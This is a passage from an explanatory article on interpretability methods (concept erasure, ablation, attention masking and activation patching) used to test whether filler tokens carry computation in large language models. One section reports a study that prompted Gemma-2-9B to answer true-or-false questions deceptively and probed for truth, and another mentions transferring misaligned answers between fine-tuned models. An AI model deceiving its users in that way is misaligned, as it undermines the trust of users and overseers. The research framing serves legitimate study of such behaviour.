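Taken at face value, the last row would mean that the model doesn't use the answer in order to give the answer. The final classifier has no input except this vector. Since it was still right on 78% of the pairs, the vector must still have contained the label in a form that the classifier could read, even though the probe no longer could. So copies at other positions can't explain the result, and the erasure must have been incomplete. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few of the vector's many dimensions, and that the rest held the same information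 redundantly. (In one of the other four models, erasing the label did cost 16.5 points.)

As a counter-test, they reversed the operation, a method they call mnestic probing. If P is the projection that erases a feature, then (I − P)h keeps only the directions the probes found and deletes everything else. As they added these directions back one round at a time, accuracy rose sharply for the label and for the two features combined, and almost as sharply for the relation between phrases. For the direction of the context, accuracy rose no faster than one would expect from adding arbitrary directions.

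Directions that looked irrelevant when the researchers removed them were nearly sufficient for the task when they were all that remained. This shows that the final classifier can use them, but it doesn't prove that the intact model relies on them, since it may have other sources of information.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the random control. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes did very little. Removing a few random directions from a very large space almost never changes the model's behaviour, so nearly any real effect will exceed that baseline. An experimenter should draw many random sets and report the spread of results. It also helps to erase directions for another decodable property as a control, such as the number of letters in the element's name, and to match how much of the activation each erasure removes.

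### A probe direction with mixed contents

A direction can pass the erasure test even if much of what the probe reads along it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to predict whether a statement is true. They prompted the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at layer 20 and the last position of the prompt into 16,384 features.

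They ranked the features in two ways. For alignment with the probe, they used |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ the feature's. For relevance to the model, they used the gradient of the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. They then subtracted sets of features from the activation and counted how often the answer flipped:

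| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Shared by both lists | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| On the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from a general breakdown. Removing features found only on the probe's list moved the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features (0.24 against 0.05), but changed the model's answers much less.

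The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their influence on the output. When they made the lists from one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. But this influence doesn't fully explain the gap, since the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers.

Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction is causally relevant. But the features most closely aligned with it are mostly not responsible for the flips. The same could be true of a probe for 74 at a dot. Erasing its direction might change the answer because that removes one component, while the part that makes the probe accurate has no effect on the answer.

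### Erasing 74 at a dot

Nobody seems to have published an erasure experiment on filler tokens. Brauer et al. and Baherwani et al. used readouts and transplants instead, so the experiment described below is a proposal.

Erasing 74 only from the dot's state after layer 30 would be a poor test. In layer 31, the dot's attention heads can read the number from the column over "tungsten", or the MLP can retrieve it again from the name. If the number was already at the dot by layer 25, the answer position may also have copied it before the erasure. Models can easily restore an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. That erasure covered every ordinary word, so restoring the property should be easier when only one dot is erased and the columns around it are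 intact.

The erasure should therefore start at the first layer where a probe finds 74 at the dot, and be repeated after every layer up to the second-to-last, which is the last one whose output can reach later positions. In DeepSeek V3, that is layer 60. Each erasure changes the activations in the layers above, so an eraser fitted to the unaltered model may fail there. Belrose and colleagues solve this by working upwards. They fit the eraser for one layer, apply it, compute the next layer from the result, and fit a new eraser there.

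Erasing part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). Repeating the erasure at every layer multiplies the collateral damage, which makes INLP unsuitable here.

The choice of positions depends on the claim:

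| Where to erase 74 | What a drop in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| One dot | The answer uses the number at that dot |
| All the dots and the label "Filler:" | The answer uses a copy somewhere in the filler |
| The filler and the question, if neither has an effect alone | The answer uses the number, and either source is enough |
| A dot where probes don't find 74 | The erasure does collateral damage |
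| Filler placed before the question | The erasure does collateral damage |

The label belongs in the second row because the logit lens found the first number most often there. The experiment also needs a case where erasure has to change the answer if it works. One option is to erase the sum at the answer position in the last layers, where the model is about to output it. If the model still answers 80, the eraser isn't working. Newly trained probes, including nonlinear ones, should check after every layer that the number is gone from the dot.

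Choosing what to erase is harder than choosing where to erase it. If the experimenter treats the 100 elements as 100 categories, LEACE makes all their average states equal, so linear readouts can no longer recover the name "tungsten" or the number. If the experimenter treats the atomic number as a single numerical target, LEACE removes only one direction and leaves most of the name intact. But if the model represents the number on a spiral, erasing one direction misses most of it, so the target should also include sines and cosines of the number. The experimenter could also fit the eraser on the age-at-death questions and apply it to questions about elements.

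The method also can't easily separate the sum from the two numbers being added. Covariances add, so an activation that has no covariance with either number has none with their sum. Erasing 74 and 6 with LEACE therefore also prevents a linear regression from recovering 80, and erasing 80 damages the linear traces of both 74 and 6. A drop in accuracy wouldn't show whether the answer position was reading the two numbers or a finished sum from the dot.

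The wrong answers might provide more evidence. LEACE replaces the erased component with its average, and the average of the numbers from 1 to 100 is about 50. If the model uses the number at the dots and still has the 6, its answers might cluster around 56 whichever element comes first, but still change with the second element. Random errors would instead suggest that the erasure caused damage.

Two-element questions are a poor place to start, because filler helps DeepSeek V3 so little on them that an erasure could remove only a small gain. The systems of equations would be better, because filler helps much more on them and they contain no name from which the model could retrieve the middle value. The model could still recompute that value from the equations, so here too the erasure would have to cover every layer.

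## Removing positions and blocking attention to them

Erasing 74 from a dot requires knowing how the model represents the number. A cruder experiment removes everything the dot holds, or blocks other positions from attending to it. This needs no probe or labels, and it works however the model represents the information. But if accuracy falls, that shows only that something about the dot mattered, not necessarily the number.

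### What to put in a dot's place

To ablate a dot, the experimenter replaces its state at every layer from which later positions can read. Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Mean ablation puts in the average state of the same dot at the same layer over many questions, and resample ablation puts in that dot's state from another question picked at random. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs, and keep whatever is constant. So the three methods answer different questions:

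| Ablation | What the dot holds afterwards | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Can the model cope with an empty state here? |
| Mean | What the reference questions have in common | Does the answer depend on anything specific to this question? |
| Resample | The common part, plus details of another question | Does the answer depend on the details being the right ones? |

If the reference questions all have carbon as the second element, the average activation at the dot still encodes carbon's atomic number, 6, so mean ablation tests only for the 74.

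Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing inserts information that misleads it, either by making one input look like another or by producing a combination that never occurred in training. If a dot resampled from an iron question leads the model to answer 32, the model reads the dot, but the lost accuracy overstates how much the model depends on it. If the dot had carried no number, the model might have retrieved 74 from somewhere else.

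To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[ loss(model with the component set to a, intact model) ]

They tested this on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component.

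### When the replacement breaks the model

A row of dots is a particularly risky place to insert zeros. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that many models keep a few enormous values at fixed places in the text. In LLaMA2-7B, these are at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. At most four of about 40,000 values in a hidden state are involved, and they barely change from one input to another. The researchers changed only these values, at the layer where they first appear:

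| LLaMA2-7B | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.95% |
| Massive values set to zero | 36.75% |
| Massive values set to their average | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. The massive values act as constants that the rest of the network depends on, and they attract much of the attention in later layers. Zeroing a full stop in this model could therefore ruin its answers even if the full stop held no information about the question.

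*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models, and the results varied widely. Zeroing the massive values raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.26 to 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting the values to their average instead did almost no harm in nearly every model.

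Zeroing can also exaggerate a signal instead of removing it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe ablations as points on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. The midpoint m = 4 carries no information about which it is. For a true statement, where the neuron's own value is a = 5, a replacement value v amounts to a dose of

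λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

The intact value, 5, has a dose of 1. The midpoint, 4, has a dose of 0, and the value for a false statement, 3, has a dose of −1. Zero has a dose of −4, so zeroing this neuron gives the rest of the network a "false" signal four times as strong as a real one. Mean ablation exactly removes the signal only if true and false statements are equally common in the reference set. If three-quarters are true, the average is 4.5 and half the signal remains.

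Average activations can be unnatural too. If a model represents numbers as points on a circle, their average lies near the centre, where the model represents no number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or "pernicious" depending on how the network responds. A fall in accuracy that occurs only when activations are replaced with zeros is poor evidence that a dot held anything useful, so at least two kinds of ablation are worth running. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeats its zero-ablation experiments with averages.

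### Cutting the input or the output

Attention blocking leaves every state in place and changes only which positions can read which. The experimenter sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does, and the remaining weights again sum to one. With a question, a row of filler and an answer, there are two useful cuts:

- The input cut prevents the filler from reading the question.
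- The output cut prevents the answer from reading the filler.

If the model does question-specific work in the filler, that work needs both connections, so either cut should remove the gain. Other explanations predict different results:

| Source of the gain | After the input cut | After the output cut |
|---|---|---|
| Question-specific work in the filler | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| The answer position's attention to filler states that are the same for every question | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
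| Greater distance between question and answer | Gain remains | Gain remains |

When the prompt contains no worked examples and the output cut covers every layer and every position after the filler, the model computes the answer exactly as it would without filler, except that the question is further away. Any gain that remains must come from the added distance.

Information can get around both cuts. In Brauer's prompts, the first number is often decodable at the label "Filler:", so dots that can't attend to the question could still get the number from the label. The word "Answer" comes after the dots and could carry information from them to the final position. The input cut also has to cover every dot. Brauer and colleagues found that at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, late filler positions give 19–23% of their attention to earlier ones, so a single uncut dot could pass information about the question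 to later dots.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star. When the model processes the word "star", it works out which panel it needs, and 16 attention heads carry that location to the colon before the answer. When the researchers stopped those heads from attending to the text from the colon, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases. When they did the same to 16 random heads from the same layers, it kept its answer in 99.8%. The drop therefore depends on which heads are blocked.

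### The masking experiments on Qwen3-235B

Baherwani and colleagues applied the input cut to Qwen3-235B on 1,000 four-digit multiplication problems, with 100 filler tokens after each question. One mask blocked the filler from attending to the worked examples, and another blocked it from attending to everything before the filler, including the question. They also measured how much the filler raised the log-probability of the correct answer.

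| Worked examples | Filler | Filler can't read | Accuracy | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | None | | 70.3% | |
| Ten | Digits of pi | No restriction | 69.8% | +0.329 |
| Ten | Digits of pi | The examples | 69.1% | +0.329 |
| Ten | Counting | No restriction | 67.9% | +0.085 |
| Ten | Counting | The examples | 67.9% | +0.086 |
| None | None | | 57.3% | |
| None | Counting | No restriction | 60.9% | +0.630 |
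| None | Counting | Everything before it | 60.7% | +0.641 |

The rows with ten examples provide little evidence about where the model computes, because filler didn't raise accuracy there and the mask didn't block attention to the question. In the last three rows, which matter more, filler raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and 3.4 of those points remained when the filler tokens couldn't attend to anything before them.

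Under that mask, each filler token can attend only to itself and the filler before it. After the first layer, the filler states therefore depend only on the filler text and its position. The same is true after every later layer, because each layer computes the filler states only from those in the layer below. The filler states are then the same whatever the two numbers in the question are, so they can't hold a partial product or any other step of the multiplication. The model must do the multiplication elsewhere, and the filler can help only in ways that don't require its states to carry information about the two numbers.

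Strictly, this applies to the masked run. The unmasked filler might do some question-specific work, but letting it read the question added only 0.2 points, so the gain doesn't depend on such work. The mask also cuts the filler off from the start of the text, which normally attracts a lot of attention. That disruption could have explained a fall in accuracy, but the gain remained.

With 1,000 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gain of 3.6 is not very secure on its own. A further set of runs, in which Baherwani and colleagues blocked one region at a time, helps with this:

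| Prompt and filler | Filler can't read | Without filler | With filler | With filler and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, counting | Everything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| No examples, counting | The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| No examples, counting | The rest of the filler | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| No examples, counting | The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
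| Ten examples, random numbers | The examples | 64.0% | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | The question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | The rest of the filler | 64.9% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | Everything before it | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Ten examples, random numbers | The system prompt | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.2% |

The model's baseline score, without examples or filler, is about 41% here but 57.3% in the earlier results, on what should be the same task. The reason is unclear, though the way a model is served can affect its score. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when the researchers ran it themselves and 99.3% through an outside provider. It is safest to compare figures only within a row.

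Even within rows, most of the differences look like noise. The four unmasked scores for counting come from the same condition but range from 47.2% to 50.8%, a wider spread than the effect of any mask. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler tokens build on one another, because accuracy fell by 2.7 points when they couldn't attend to each other. They also call the examples the most important region for random-number filler, because blocking them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. But blocking the system prompt lowered it by 1.9, and blocking everything, including the examples and system prompt, raised it by 2.0.

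The main finding holds up. Even when filler tokens could not attend to any earlier tokens, the model scored higher with them than without them, by 7.0 points with no examples and by 4.1 points with ten.

Baherwani and colleagues also describe an output cut, in which the answer tokens can't attend to the filler, but they report no result for it. So it is still unknown whether the answer position uses the constant filler states or whether the longer distance alone is enough.

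### Why the result doesn't settle other cases

The masking experiments cover one model, Qwen3-235B, and one task. Even for that model, the probing and patching experiments used a different task, counting variables in code, so the masking results don't show what the filler does on that task.

In other models, filler that can't attend to the question seems not to help. The placement tests described earlier, which amount to an input cut, showed little or no gain in DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Opus 4.5, though they also changed the filler's distance from the answer. Transplants, covered in the next section, provide better evidence. Brauer and colleagues found that giving DeepSeek V3 the filler states from a different question can change its answer, which couldn't happen if those states were the same for every question.

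The size of the gain also differs, since filler nearly doubles DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations. A useful test there would block attention from the filler positions to the text before them, ideally except to the first token of the prompt, to limit disruption to the model. If accuracy fell back to its level without filler, the gain would depend on the filler positions attending to the question.

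### Copies and backups

Removing a position can have no effect even though the model uses it. Suppose that the third and the seventh dot both hold 74 and that the answer position can use either copy. On 100 questions, the results might be:

| Dots removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Third | 60 |
| Seventh | 60 |
| Both | 30 |

An experimenter who tests one dot at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for half of the correct answers.

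Whether an experiment detects a copy can also depend on the type of intervention. Say the third and seventh dots both hold the number 74, and an attention head gives each a weight of 0.5, so it reads 0.5 × 74 + 0.5 × 74 = 74. If the experimenter blocks attention to the third dot, its weight moves to the seventh and the head still reads 74, so the experiment misses the copy. Mean ablation would detect it, because if the third dot's number is replaced with an average of 50 and the weights don't change, the head reads 62.

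Something similar happens with attention heads in real models. In GPT-2 Small, three heads are mainly responsible for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

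Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be completely inactive in the intact model, in which case measuring components one at a time can't distinguish it from an irrelevant one. They therefore remove the main heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. This method scores 0.941 at identifying the known backups, against 0.665 for the strongest method that uses only the intact model, where 0.5 is chance. The same procedure would work for dots. In the example above, removing the seventh dot makes no difference at first, but once the third dot is gone, removing the seventh means the model gets 30 fewer answers right.

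Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on at all. They propose that some components constantly oppose a strong signal, in proportion to its size. If one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3 in response, removing the first lowers the score by only 7, because the second no longer subtracts 3. They tested 81 directions in four models on true-or-false questions. Of these, 68 responded to the signal in proportion to its size, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. On either account, a small drop after an ablation doesn't prove that the removed component's contribution was small.

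Models probably also have more than one way to retrieve a fact such as tungsten's atomic number. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for small sets of layers that were enough to process the name when the skipped layers received states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. For 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, they found a second set of layers that also worked. In LLaMA, the usual set finished at layer 4.6 on average and the alternative at layer 13.9.

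The redundancy is between layers at the same token position. When Hochman and colleagues let the usual layers finish and then overwrote the name's states in all the layers above, the model lost the right answer more than 99% of the time. So ablating the "tungsten" column at only a few layers could leave a later layer to retrieve 74, while ablating it in every later layer as well should prevent this. Hochman and colleagues caution that the alternative layers may play no part in an ordinary run. Their experiments show only that the model can retrieve a fact in two ways.

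An experimenter should therefore remove dots in groups as well as one at a time, up to the whole row. It also helps to keep one dot and remove the rest.

### Keeping or removing punctuation

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models were GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. One layer at a time, the researchers zeroed the activations at full stops and question marks to test whether the model needs them, or at every other position to test whether the punctuation alone is enough.

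| Model | Layers where punctuation is both needed and enough |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None |

In GPT-2, full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers, which suggests that the model gathers information about each sentence at the full stop that ends it. A swap experiment supports this. The researchers replaced the state at the first full stop with one from a different text, then asked the model about that other text. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that fitted the other text was just above 20% in the earliest layers, jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. Swapping the words of the first sentence stopped having much effect at the same layer, so the information seems to move from the sentence to its full stop around there. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

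The results for question marks are less informative. The question comes last in the prompt, so the model probably gives its answer from the question mark, and in the last layers the position it answers from has to be both necessary and sufficient.

Zeroing makes some of the other results hard to interpret too. Keeping only the punctuation also zeroes the first token, where many models have their massive values. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing those values in Gemma 2 2B raised its perplexity from 8.05 to 101.73. Gemma may have failed the test in some layers because the intervention broke the model, rather than because its punctuation held too little information.

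At layer 4 of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy was high when they kept only the question mark, but low when they zeroed only the full stops and kept the question mark and all the words. They suspected that the other tokens dilute the question mark, and accuracy did fall steadily as they kept more of them. So a position can be sufficient on its own but not when other tokens are present, presumably because they compete with it for attention. Likewise, a single dot that passes a keep-only test may have little influence on the answer when the rest of the row is present.

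## Transplanting activations from another run

Removing a dot, or blocking attention to it, can show that the answer depends on something at the dot, but not what that something is. Activation patching is a more specific test because it lets the experimenter predict which answer will replace the original, rather than only that the answer will get worse. The experimenter runs the model on a different question, saves the activations at the dots, and copies them into the run on the original question. If the dots in a question about iron plus carbon hold what the model uses to get 32, copying their activations into the tungsten question should move the answer from 80 towards 32.

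Researchers also call the method causal tracing or an interchange intervention. The donor run supplies the activations, and the target run receives them.

### Choosing the two questions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which for our example goes as follows:

1. Choose a target question and a donor question that differ in one respect, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon.
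2. Run the model on the donor question and save the activations in the chosen cells, say those of the dots at layer 30.
3. Run the model on the target question, but overwrite the same cells with the saved activations. Every other cell works as usual on whatever input it now receives.
4. Compare the output with what the model gives on each question without patching.
5. Repeat for other cells.

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre helps to find where the model handles the landmark, while patching from a prompt in Italian helps to find where it represents the language. Our two questions differ only in the first element. If a dot merely signals that a bare number should follow, it carries the same information in both runs, so copying its activations changes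 nothing.

The two questions should also have the same number of tokens. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. A key transplanted from a longer question would therefore encode the wrong position.

Some earlier studies created the second run by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a similar word. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the largest effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. This may be partly because noise disrupts the model's ordinary mechanisms. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, the heads that pick the name normally give the right one 58% of their attention.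 With noise, they gave it 26% and the wrong name 21%. When the names were swapped instead, the heads worked normally with the roles reversed, so Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps where possible.

Even a well-matched donor creates an unusual state, because in an ordinary run a question about tungsten is never followed by dots carrying activations from a question about iron. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* warns that a copied value can be natural on its own but not fit the values around it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. This is another reason to keep the two questions as similar as possible.

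Controls help separate a specific effect from a general disturbance. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two when patching attention heads. One uses a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads. For the dots, one control would be to copy them from a donor question about gold plus oxygen (79 + 8), which should make 87 more likely, not 32. Another would be to copy the same number of other positions from the iron question.

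### Measuring how far the answer moves

The simplest measure is whether the model now gives the donor's answer, but a patch can have a large effect without going that far. A finer measure uses logits, the scores that the output layer gives each token before the softmax. Write LD for the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the target's answer. Fractional recovery is then

R = (LD patched − LD target) / (LD donor − LD target)

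It is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the difference all the way to its value in the donor run. With invented logits, the tungsten example might look like this:

| Run | Logit of 32 | Logit of 80 | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (tungsten + carbon) | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| Donor (iron + carbon) | 15 | 7 | +8 |
| Target with the donor's dots | 11 | 13 | −2 |

R = (−2 + 8) / (8 + 8) = 0.375. The model still answers 80, so there is no swap. But if most other numbers have logits between 6 and 11, the number 32 may have risen from 90th place to fourth. In that case, the same patch has no effect measured by swaps, a moderate effect measured by R and a very large effect measured by rank.

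The logit difference can also mislead. If the patch had left the logit of 32 at 6 and only damaged the answer 80, lowering its logit from 14 to 8, R would again be 0.375, although nothing about iron had reached the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other metrics, but for this reason they advise checking the two answers separately. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) guard against such damage by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

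Probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This can change which token position seems to matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at the subject tokens of factual questions, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

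Probability also hides components that work against the right answer. In the experiments on names, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, the metric did not reveal a head that other researchers had already shown to be harmful.

### What each direction of patching shows

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the original activations are necessary to keep it. The results can differ, as a hypothetical pair of dots illustrates:

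| What the answer position needs | Restore one dot | Corrupt one dot |
|---|---|---|
| Information from both dots | Answer still wrong | Answer lost |
| The same information from either dot | Answer restored | Answer unchanged |

In the first row, restoring one dot at a time makes both dots look irrelevant. In the second row, corrupting one dot at a time makes both look irrelevant, as in the earlier example of two dots that both hold 74.

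If the model answers two matched questions correctly, one transplant between them provides both kinds of evidence. A rise in the logit of 32 means the donor's dots carry useful information about iron. A fall in the logit of 80 means the target run was relying on its own dots, unless the patch broke something.

Both directions matter in practice. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained models of four to eight billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. They then let each original model generate text from its fine-tuned version's KV cache, and the other way round. Examples of all four possible outcomes occurred:

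| | Fine-tuned model loses the behaviour without its own cache | Fine-tuned model keeps the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Its cache gives the behaviour to the original model | Replying in German | Writing out reasoning when told not to (Llama) |
| Its cache doesn't | Misaligned answers (Qwen, with the last prompt token left out of the patch) | Extracting records as JSON |

The positions with the most influence were mostly tokens that had been identical in every training example, such as the markers around the user's message. A row of dots is also identical in every prompt, so a model could plausibly keep information there. But this result comes from comparing two versions of a model, not two questions.

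A cell can be sufficient to change the answer even if the computation happened elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because that output already includes the head's contribution. Similarly, a dot that received an already computed 80 from another position could be sufficient to change the answer.

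### Transplanting the whole row of dots

A patch can help locate a computation only if it leaves some positions unpatched. Qasim and colleagues proved that the residual streams at all positions after any one layer determine the model's output, so copying an entire layer from the donor run makes the model give the donor's answer, whichever layer is copied. They confirmed this at every layer in tests on models with up to four billion parameters.

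Copying only the dots, and only at layer 30, has the same weakness as erasing a number at a single layer, because the dots can read the target's question again from layer 31 on. A KV-cache transplant avoids this by replacing the dots' keys and values at every layer, so the only dots later positions can read are the donor's. Fixed matrices produce keys and values from the residual stream, so later positions receive exactly what they would if the experimenter had copied the dots' entire columns. However, the result doesn't show what individual layers contribute. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of patching several neighbouring layers together is typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects, so the total can't be divided among the layers afterwards.

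Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3. Their simplest task adds a given number to one fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. A suitable donor question would ask about Elizabeth I, who died at 69, plus the same 93. If the dots carry the age, the answer should move towards 162. They also used systems of equations, with pairs that shared the arithmetic in the final question but gave the queried variable a different value. With 100 dots, the results were:

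| Task | Pairs | Rank of the donor's answer before | Rank after | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 500 | 96 (81–108) | 11 (8–13) | 13% (11–16%) |
| Systems of equations | 409 | 236 (201–283) | 15 (12–20) | 6.4% (4.2–8.8%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. On the one-fact task, the effect also appeared with counting filler and with as few as ten filler tokens, and grew with the length of the filler. When the model got the donor question right and the target question wrong, the share of full swaps rose to 22% (15–32%).

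These results are good evidence that the answer causally depends on question-specific information at the filler positions, so the dots do more than add distance or give the answer position something constant to attend to. The systems of equations are especially useful because the donor's dots can't be supplying the name of an element or a person for the answer position to look up. But the dots could still be supplying an earlier number in the chain, from which the answer position computes the rest.

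### Why the rank moves more than the answer

The transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11, but the model gave that answer on only about one question in eight. This is partly due to how ranks work. DeepSeek V3's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so a number ranked 96th is already in the top 0.1%. Many of the candidates above it probably have tiny, similar probabilities, so a moderate rise in its logit can carry it past dozens of them, but beating the target's own answer takes a much larger rise.

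The transplant also leaves the target's question in place, which would pull the answer back towards 128. The answer position still attends a little to the question and can retrieve Mozart's age from there. At layer 40, the share of its attention that goes to the filler grows from 13% with ten dots to 18% with 100, which fits the finding that longer transplants have more effect. The label "Answer:" could also pull the answer towards 128, if its states come from the target's original run and so reflect the target's dots.

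On the systems of equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs, but to the donor's answer in only 6.4%. In the other 28.3%, the model gave a number that was neither its original answer nor the donor's. Some of these answers may come from general disruption. Others may mix the two problems, for example by combining a value from the donor's dots with a step worked out from the target's equations. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help distinguish these cases.

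The rise in the donor answer's rank also needs a comparison, because a transplant that lowers the model's confidence in its own answer could move up many numbers of similar size, including the donor's answer. The best check would be to measure how far unrelated numbers rise. An experiment with two-element questions provides a different check by comparing positions within the filler.

### Transplanting one number at a time

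On two-element questions, the logit lens finds the first number mostly early in the filler and the second number later. Brauer and colleagues tested whether these positions also affect the answer. Their filler had 53 positions, made up of 50 dots and a few surrounding tokens. They labelled a position as carrying the first or second number if, at one or more layers, that number was the lens's top number on more than 15% of correctly answered questions. This gave 12 positions for the first number and 16 for the second, and a position could be in both groups.

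In each pair of questions, they kept one element fixed and varied the other, using only questions that the model got right:

| What they transplanted | Positions | Rise in rank of the donor's answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First element differs (405 pairs, starting rank 88)** | | | |
| All filler | 53 | 70 (61–85) | 7.4% |
| Positions where the lens finds the first number | 12 | 65 (54–76) | 4.4% |
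| The rest | 41 | 12 (9–16) | 0.0% |
| **Second element differs (436 pairs, starting rank 90)** | | | |
| All filler | 53 | 58 (44–73) | 2.8% |
| Positions where the lens finds the second number | 16 | 49 (38–63) | 1.1% |
| The rest | 37 | 12 (9–16) | 0.2% |

The prediction is clearer when both questions share an element. Suppose the target is tungsten plus carbon (74 + 6) and the donor is iron plus oxygen (26 + 8). If the transplanted dots carry both donor numbers, the answer might move to 32, 34 or 82, depending on which numbers the answer position reads from them. Measuring only the donor's answer, 34, would miss the other two. If the donor is instead iron plus carbon, the 6 is the same in both runs, so copying it does almost nothing, and any shift towards 32 comes from the change of the first element.

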